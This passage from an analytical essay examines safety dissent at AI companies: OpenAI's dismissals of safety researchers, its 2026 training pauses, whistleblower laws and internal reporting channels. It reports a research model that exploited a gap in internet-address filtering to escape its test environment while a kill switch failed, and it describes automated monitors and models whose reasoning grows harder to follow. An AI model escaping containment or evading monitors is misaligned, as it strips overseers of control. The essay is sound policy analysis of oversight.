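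His argument is weakest against the safety objections. If Claude cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, or one side's soldiers from the other's, deploying it sooner does not help the army that depends on it. DuPont's engineers made the same kind of objection at Hanford when they insisted on spare fuel channels, and the race with Germany was a reason to listen to them.

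## OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers and its training pauses

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo warning that the company could not stop foreign agents from stealing its models or research secrets. He was most worried about the Chinese government. Anyone who wanted OpenAI to stay ahead of China had a reason to welcome this objection. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024.

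### Aschenbrenner's memo and his dismissal

The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner together with Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning, for allegedly leaking information. Nobody outside the company knew what they were supposed to have leaked, according to the article. Silicon UK reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

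Aschenbrenner gave his side on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that these were the details "at least according to Leopold". Aschenbrenner said he had shown the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly found it useful, and had also sent it to members of the board some weeks later, after a serious security incident. By his account, HR then formally warned him for going to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

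He said the leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and sent the document to three outside researchers for comment, which he described as normal at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

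If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI fired him in retaliation for using a dissent channel, since a board has power over managers but does not run the training schedule. John Houbolt also went over his managers' heads at NASA, and he kept his job. The remark about racism is stranger because, by Aschenbrenner's account, naming an adversary counted against the objector at OpenAI, whereas officials at Port Chicago used the enemy as an argument against the men who objected.

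Aschenbrenner's dismissal has other possible explanations. The Decoder describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who took part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, so he may have been on the losing side of a power struggle. He also says he sent an internal document outside the company. Someone who believes that Chinese spies are after OpenAI's secrets should expect the company to monitor what its researchers send out, and if OpenAI took his memo seriously, it might have become stricter about documents like his.

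### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three more members of its safety staff around 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

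OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not disclose them, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The table combines the letter with each researcher's separate statements.

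| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
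| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI did not publicly connect the dismissals with METR. But according to the Wall Street Journal's first report, summarised by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. This fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard, so their outside contacts probably played a part. The dispute is over whether those contacts broke a rule.

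Outsiders can't judge that without seeing the rule or the messages. Korbak says he was given the reason only verbally. The letter argues that the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent and that policies for it "were being developed in real time". If so, Korbak may not have broken any clear rule, though he also lacked clear permission. Wang's case is different because a company could dismiss an employee for reading an executive's email regardless of the employee's views on safety. If her explanation is true, the incident was a minor accident that she reported herself.

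The three also denied leaking to the news site The Information, which had reported on 1 September that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model raised security concerns. They said the article had hurt their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a memo from the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Either could be true on the public evidence. The story closely matches Aschenbrenner's. In both cases, OpenAI objected to information leaving the company, and the researchers said they had removed the sensitive parts and that such exchanges had been normal until then.

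### Did anyone mention a rival?

OpenAI's 2026 dismissals of safety researchers don't show an outside threat silencing objections. Neither the company's public statements about the dismissals nor the researchers' letter gives China, another company or any other adversary as a reason for what happened. OpenAI cited policies, procedures and trust. The word "race" appears once in the letter, where the researchers quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, arguing for caution. He wants to avoid "a race into unmonitorable architectures", meaning AI systems whose reasoning people can't follow.

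So the case is mainly about secrecy and trust, and it is poor evidence that threat framing silences people. Competition could still be a reason for the secrecy, since information about a new model is sensitive partly because rivals could copy it. Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable, and nobody can negotiate such a promise without discussing their own plans with outsiders. If competition makes a company more secretive, staff who work on agreements to restrain competition are among the first to come into conflict with its secrecy rules. But OpenAI did not say that it was protecting secrets from rivals, so the link to competition remains a guess.

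### Whether the dismissals frightened colleagues

Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone had to guess what was allowed. Wang warned that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

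An unexplained dismissal could plausibly raise C, what a person stands to lose by speaking, more than an explained one. If OpenAI had published the exact violation, researchers who had done nothing similar could have worried less. Korbak also said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, which colleagues would remember.

The evidence that OpenAI's safety staff were silenced is weak. The dismissed researchers are describing other people's feelings, and they have an interest in showing that the company acted badly. There is no public survey of safety staff from before and after the dismissals, and no count of concerns raised or messages sent to METR. The anonymous employees who described their fears to Mills in November were still arguing with colleagues, and they might have withheld their names even without the dismissals.

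Any effect might also be narrower than the letter suggests. A researcher could keep objecting in internal meetings but answer fewer of an outside evaluator's questions, which would be hard to see from a count of internal objections. This would matter because outsiders sometimes find what a company has not disclosed. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) say in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until external investigators found it. All three are critics who help AI whistleblowers, and Turner is the researcher who left Google over its military contract.

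They also point to the timing. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, two days before the dismissals. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as a pretext to reduce METR's access. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise and to write down how staff may work with outside groups. A written rule would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because everyone else would know what they could safely do.

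### What stopped training in August and September

OpenAI also stopped some of its work twice that summer and autumn, to its own disadvantage. The main source for August is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the main source for September is its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In the table, reinforcement learning means training that rewards a model for successful actions.

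| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra had critical hacking ability | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Work that stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | 20 September to 1 October |
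| Work that stayed on hold | The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra, as of 18 August | None; the pause is over |

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that its model Astra belonged in the "Critical" category of its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

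The August measures went beyond a two-week break. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume, giving priority to safety and alignment work. The company said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring a model's work took about 20 percent as much computing as the work itself.

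Under a new OpenAI rule, automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams when they detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry on, as the *Columbia* inquiry wanted. However, the rule applies only to dangers the monitors detect, so a researcher with a vaguer worry cannot use it to force a pause.

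TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model in the September incident found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), the company set out to improve its test security again because its upgrades after the Hugging Face incident had not been enough. By November, OpenAI ran its most advanced training without live internet access, and a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

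### Who decided, and what the pauses say about dissent

OpenAI presents the pauses as company decisions. The Next Web pointed out in August that OpenAI had not said who made that month's decision. Without a name or an account of the discussion, outsiders cannot tell whether a worried researcher persuaded an executive or the executives were already alarmed.

Both times, OpenAI paused training after something that was hard to ignore. A model had escaped, and in August a test had also shown a dangerous ability. The pauses therefore don't show that a staff member could have stopped a run beforehand by saying that the test environment looked weak. The same doubt applies to the Navy's reforms, which came after the loss of *Thresher*.

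Publicity may have mattered too. House Democrats had written to OpenAI demanding answers about its agents. There is less evidence of a government order. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI paused training in August although Anthropic, its closest American competitor, did not, so a company could pause alone, at least briefly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work.

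In August, Pachocki did cite an outside danger, but as a reason for more safety work. He told reporters that he felt urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). If another developer will soon have a model that can break into well-protected systems, OpenAI has to learn how to contain and defend against one. In the speaking-up rule, the outside danger raises L, the loss a safety measure would avert. A manager could use the same statement to argue for building the model faster, so its effect depends on which conclusion the company draws from it.

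By December, OpenAI was using the competitive harm from pausing to argue for common rules. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post in which Altman, Brockman and OpenAI said that pausing had hurt the company competitively and that a company holding back alone could fall behind. They proposed requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models passed agreed thresholds. This is the race argument again, but used to support a joint slowdown. The post did not specify where the thresholds would be or how a developer would show that its safeguards were adequate.

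### A safety rule with an exception for competitors

Axios reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra down until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI first published the framework in 2023, so it was following a rule it had written before the pressure began.

But OpenAI had also added an exception for competition to its safety rules. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* describes a revision that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would use this power cautiously. The exception makes OpenAI's safety standard depend partly on its least careful competitor, and if several companies adopted it, each could lower its standard in response to the others. A manager can also cite the exception as official policy when an engineer insists on the original requirement.

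OpenAI did not say in August that it was relying on the exception, and it tightened its safeguards instead. It was rewriting the framework during the August pause because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI will face a harder test when a competitor has already released something as dangerous as the model it is holding back.

The pauses did not settle every safety concern about Astra. Korbak had been investigating why people found the reasoning of Astra-class models harder to follow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though, as Koch and his co-authors note, its own documentation said the model was harder to monitor. OpenAI had not simply ignored the problem, since Pachocki had acknowledged it publicly. But while the company was willing to stop training to repair a leaking test environment, it did not treat the reduced readability of the model's reasoning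 as a reason to withhold it.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and emphasised that OpenAI had disbanded the team just before slowing Astra down.

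On 18 August The Next Web added a correction to the top of its article. An OpenAI spokesperson had told it, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

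Both accounts describe separate senior people in charge of separate risks, but they differ over whether to call these people a team. The correction matters most for how independent they are. The original article said that senior people inside the teams shipping the product now made the decisions about dangerous models. If those people in fact report to the head of safety, they have at least one superior whose main job is something other than releasing the model, though NASA's technical authorities are still more independent.

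The Next Web also gave an argument for the change. A central safety team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", and specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. But someone who has to assess several dangers at once needs an overall view, and a specialist who works every day with the people building a model may find it harder to tell them to stop. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on self-improving AI.

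OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. As with the dismissals, the stated reason had nothing to do with China. A company that expects investors to examine its costs can weaken a safety review without considering an adversary. The August slowdown shows that some part of the old or new system still worked.

### David Robinson's criticism

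On 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who was leaving OpenAI after three and a half years, partly spent on safety work. He called the company's culture "broken", according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). He argued that safety controls repeatedly failed across the industry, and that companies trying to build minds more capable than people should be as strict as nuclear power plants.

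This is safety dissent in the strict sense. Its timing is weak evidence of whether the dismissals frightened people, because someone who is already leaving has less to lose. But it shows that at least one experienced insider thought the pauses had not fixed the underlying problem.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. That assurance is hard to accept because a model had gotten onto the internet less than two weeks earlier. On the other hand, Jain, a safety official, had publicly supported OpenAI's decision to delay the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it did not meet the company's safety standards.

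OpenAI had already addressed Robinson's comparison with nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in other safety-critical industries. The company called this an aspiration because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than reactors or aircraft. Robinson could reply that a nuclear operator who cannot yet make the safety case does not start the reactor. OpenAI dismissed Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases, within days of publishing these guidelines.

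## Legal protection and internal channels for AI staff

David Robinson criticised OpenAI in print in October 2026, after leaving the company. A researcher who did the same in early 2024 might have lost a lot of money. At the time, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

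The agreements took away much of the freedom to speak that people usually gain by resigning. Under them, what a speaker stood to lose (C in the speaking-up rule) stayed high even after the speaker left.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two came from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop using such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, to allow open criticism, and to provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body with the right expertise. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public if those routes failed. The signers accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

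The letter gave few details of what had gone wrong. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's remarks to the New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signers may have said so little because of the confidentiality agreements or because they had nothing worse to report, and outsiders could not tell which.

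Kokotajlo told the newspaper that people at OpenAI were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. But OpenAI kept former staff quiet with a contract protecting its reputation, and a company with no foreign rival could have used the same contract.

### California's SB 53

Before 2026, California law protected AI workers who reported that their employer had broken the law, but not those who reported a danger that broke no law. Few laws then covered the dangers that worried the letter's signers. SB 53, a state law signed in September 2025, partly fills this gap for staff at companies that train the largest models.

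The main provision, which FindLaw reproduces, bars these companies from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report and must make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.

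According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law's protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and exclude contractors. That might mean anyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that late amendments narrowed the group of covered employees.

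A catastrophic risk must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An engineer who had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have struggled to show that it could cause that much harm. In New York, a danger to one person can be enough.

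SB 53 gives staff stronger protection when the company has broken its own promises. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, so ignoring it violates state law, and any employee who reports the violation is protected. If a manager skips a test that the framework requires because a competitor is about to release a model, an engineer who tells the attorney general has a good legal position.

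The engineer has weaker legal protection if the framework itself allows the change, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does in its exception for competition. An engineer who reports that OpenAI has used this exception may not be reporting a violation, and would have to prove a catastrophic danger instead.

### Proving retaliation, and the duty to reply

Companies seldom admit to retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

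SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it covers. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A court can also order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and when deciding, it must consider whether the retaliation would scare colleagues out of reporting. The court can't use this provision to halt the release of a dangerous model.

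The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the smallest of these companies takes in $10,000 in about ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more than the fine.

Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who reported each month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This helps prevent blocking, since a middle manager can't lawfully keep a report from the board forever.

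LawAI points out several weaknesses. A company may put its own lawyers in charge of the process, although their duty is to the company. The law doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem. An employee who uses the channel in good faith may still have no claim for retaliation, because that claim also requires reasonable cause.

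### European rules

The European Union's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. Whistleblowers can report directly to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an encrypted reporting tool since November 2025.

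Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employer with 50 or more workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

The directive covers only breaches of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach. Distance is a bigger problem. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but European law offers her little practical help if her Californian employer then dismisses her.

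### The bill in Congress

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has usually protected staff in one industry at a time, often after a scandal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed that the bill was still before a Senate committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of August 2026, the protections were still a proposal.

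| | California's SB 53 | EU rules on the AI Act | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees, but only some of them for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors, applicants and some colleagues and relatives | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Only above 50 casualties or $1 billion | Not covered | "Substantial and specific" dangers |
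| Going to the public | Not explicitly protected | Protected in some circumstances | Not protected |
| Company's duty to reply | Monthly updates | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback within three months | None |

The bill would also protect employees who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI, including by theft, so in this case an outside threat would give employees more protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner described this danger in his memo on Chinese espionage. If the bill had been law in 2024, and if his account is right, he could have argued that OpenAI dismissed him for a protected report.

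Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but identify a serious flaw. The bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while the company could cite any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. The condition resembles the definition of disregard as setting a concern aside without answering it. That definition is useful for judging managers afterwards, but it is a poor condition for protection because an employee has to decide whether to speak before anyone knows how well the company will respond.

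The bill also leaves out some of the people most likely to find a hidden fault. An evaluator at an outside organisation may test a model before its release and discover that the developer has reported the results selectively. Because the evaluator doesn't work for the developer, they don't meet the bill's definition of a covered individual. A 2002 law protecting whistleblowers at public companies had a similar gap. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that law, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later changed the law to include subsidiaries.

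Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover visas and shares explicitly. The bill offers double back pay, but much of an AI researcher's pay may be in unvested shares, and courts have not settled how to treat these. A foreign researcher whose right to stay in the country depends on the job could have to leave years before winning a lawsuit.

A federal law could also replace state protections with weaker ones. The Great American AI Act, a draft from two House members, combined whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But by December there were three new or revised federal bills that would not override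 stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### What changes when the work is classified

Legal protection depends partly on who a model is for. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the whistleblower directive doesn't change the rules on classified information. So an engineer may be protected when reporting a fault in a commercial model, but not when reporting the same fault after the company installs the model on a classified network.

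Government work also brings some legal protection. Since 2013 a federal law has protected employees of government contractors who report wrongdoing, and a parallel law protects employees of military contractors. Both laws cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer on an unclassified Pentagon contract may therefore have better federal protection than a colleague working on a public chatbot.

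The main exception in the contractor laws is for disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies. A separate law protects intelligence contractors' staff, but only if they report to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or a congressional intelligence committee. The executive branch enforces this law, so an employee can't simply sue. Anyone who gives classified information to a newspaper risks prosecution.

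The government can also end someone's career without dismissing them, by withholding the security clearance that classified work requires. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that outside bodies generally may not review the merits of these decisions. Oppenheimer lost his influence in 1954 when the government revoked his clearance. When an AI company signs a large classified contract, the government gains similar power over the staff who work on it.

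An outside threat can weaken dissent even if nobody plans to silence anyone or uses the threat as an argument. The threat justifies classifying the work, and classification reduces the number of people an engineer may tell about a safety concern. A company may accept classified work for money or out of patriotism, but its engineers come under these rules either way.

### The companies' own channels

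OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline around the time of the "Right to Warn" letter and later published a policy on raising concerns. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* said the policy lacked specific protections. Reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee sued. This is better than reporting to the head of the product, because lawyers don't set the training schedule. But their job is to limit the company's liability, and a written record that a model is dangerous may increase it.

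Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, staff could anonymously report a breach of the policy to a Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerned that officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. The Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder and the chief science officer. He understood the models and had the authority to act, but he also helped lead the research that a report might delay.

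Kaplan would understand a technical warning that OpenAI's lawyers might not, but he was more involved in the schedule and had more reason to want the work to continue. In the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, the engineers who can withhold agreement have the technical knowledge and no responsibility for the schedule.

The least settled issue is whether staff may talk to outside evaluators. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, two of them said the reason was their contact with outside organisations. SB 53 would give such contact little protection, since an organisation like METR is neither a government authority nor a manager. An employee can safely report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but needs the company's permission to discuss it with outside evaluators the company has hired to look for such dangers.

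### Do staff trust these channels?

Most of the evidence comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports AI insiders and lobbies for stronger protection. Its founder, Karl Koch, also helped write several of the legal analyses described here, so these are not independent sources. In interviews described in *Call on AI Companies*, current and former staff at the leading companies often did not know, understand or trust the internal systems. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using it.

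The second worry is hard for any law to address. A court can reverse a dismissal, but it can't easily tell why a manager stopped inviting someone to meetings. Quotations can't show how common these views are. AIWI has designed an anonymous survey of staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI that would be more informative. It includes questions about small details that only an insider would know, to exclude impostors without asking for names. But people with a grievance may be more likely to respond, and the most frightened may not respond at all.

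AIWI has also collected cases of insiders who raised concerns at AI and technology companies, 6 of them named and 16 anonymous. AIWI found that in most cases the person went outside the company only after complaining internally had failed. This suggests that most of these people were willing to use internal channels, but the sample leaves out every concern that a manager fixed, so it can't show how often those channels work.

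### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control.

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
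2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The last two layers could raise p, the chance that an objection changes a decision. An auditor doesn't have to meet the release date, and a board committee has authority over the people who do. It would also be harder for a company to hide a known problem from its directors. But the information in this scheme comes from teams and auditors, and the scheme gives an individual who disagrees with the team no way to report it. In 1945, officials similarly let a panel of four physicists speak for the Chicago scientists.

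The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since put some pressure on companies over the third layer. Its SI Force, which works on super intelligence, gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

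How useful the auditors are will depend on what staff are allowed to tell them. An auditor who sees only the files management selects will probably miss any worry an engineer has not written down. As Koch and his co-authors complain, a company under voluntary rules can share what it wants and hide the rest. A written guarantee that any employee may talk to the auditor in private would be a small burden, and would also settle the central question in the October dismissals.

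### The nuclear regulator's process

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has had a formal process for dissent since 1980. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion". Managers appoint a panel of people who were not directly involved in the decision, and the employee can suggest one of its members. The panel reviews the evidence and writes a report. A senior manager then rules on the objection, and the employee can appeal to the top of the agency.

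Michael Peck, who had been the senior NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the Californian coast, used the process in 2013. He argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and he wanted it to shut down until its owner could show that it was safe. The panel disagreed. In September 2014, more than a year after he filed, the agency rejected his appeal, and the plant kept running.

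Peck lost, but under the definition used here the NRC did not disregard him, because it answered his argument in writing. Outsiders could later read the dispute and judge the reasons. Alex Turner, at Google, never got a written answer to his 25-page proposal.

The process is an imperfect model for AI companies. Some employees who filed differing views have told the agency that doing so hurt their careers. The process is also slow. A year may be acceptable for a question about earthquakes at a plant that has operated for decades, but an AI company may release several models in that time. And the NRC regulates reactors rather than selling them, so its managers have less to lose from a delay than an AI executive.

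### A warning two days before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday because a rival will release one on Friday. On Tuesday morning, an engineer discovers that the safety team tested the monitoring system on an older version of the model, so nobody knows whether it can detect the new version trying to break out of a test environment. Repeating the test would take three days. The table shows what happens to her concern in two imaginary channels.

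| Time | Weak channel | Strong channel |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | She writes to a hotline run by the legal department | She writes to a safety officer who doesn't report to anyone responsible for the release |
| Tuesday afternoon | She gets an automatic reply, and her manager says they can look at it after the launch | The officer confirms that the test used the wrong version and puts the release on hold |
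| Wednesday | A lawyer asks for more details | The product head must write down what a three-day delay would cost; an outside evaluator reads both sides |
| Thursday | The company releases the model | The chief executive orders the test or overrules the hold in writing, and the board gets a copy |
| A month later | She receives her first update | The board checks whether the decision was sound |

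Nobody in the weak channel punishes the engineer or lies to her, and the company may have met every deadline in SB 53. Even the EU's seven-day deadline for acknowledging a report would fall after the release. Lawmakers wrote these deadlines for investigating wrongdoing rather than stopping a release that is days away.

The speaking-up rule shows why legal protection is not enough in this case. Let L be 100, D be 30 and C be 5, again with invented numbers. If the weak channel gives her objection a 2 percent chance of working (p), then p × (L − D) is only 1.4, which is less than C, and she stays silent. A law that halves C to 2.5 does not change that, because 1.4 is still less than C. If the strong channel raises p to 30 percent, p × (L − D) is 21, which is more than C even without the new law, and she speaks.

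The strong channel also makes the product head defend the race argument. Even if the rival releases on Friday, the company still has to work out what it would lose by releasing on Sunday. Sometimes it would lose a lot. If the new model can repair a security flaw that criminals are already exploiting, a three-day delay may do more harm than skipping the test, and the chief executive would be right to overrule the hold. The written record would then show that someone had answered the engineer's concern.

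Holds also delay releases. If a company releases ten models a year and someone delays each by three days, it loses a month, and some employees might use the procedure to obstruct a product they dislike. The safety officer therefore needs to reject weak objections within hours. A time limit on each hold, like the ten days in Turner's proposal to Google, would also help.

### Leaks and cleared recipients

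The strongest objection to open channels, raised by people who take the outside threat seriously, is that safety reports can contain dangerous information. A good report may explain how to get past a model's safeguards or describe a training method that a competitor lacks, so a file of them would be valuable to a Chinese developer or a criminal. A company would be right to worry that some reports would reach the wrong people if every worried employee could send one to anybody.

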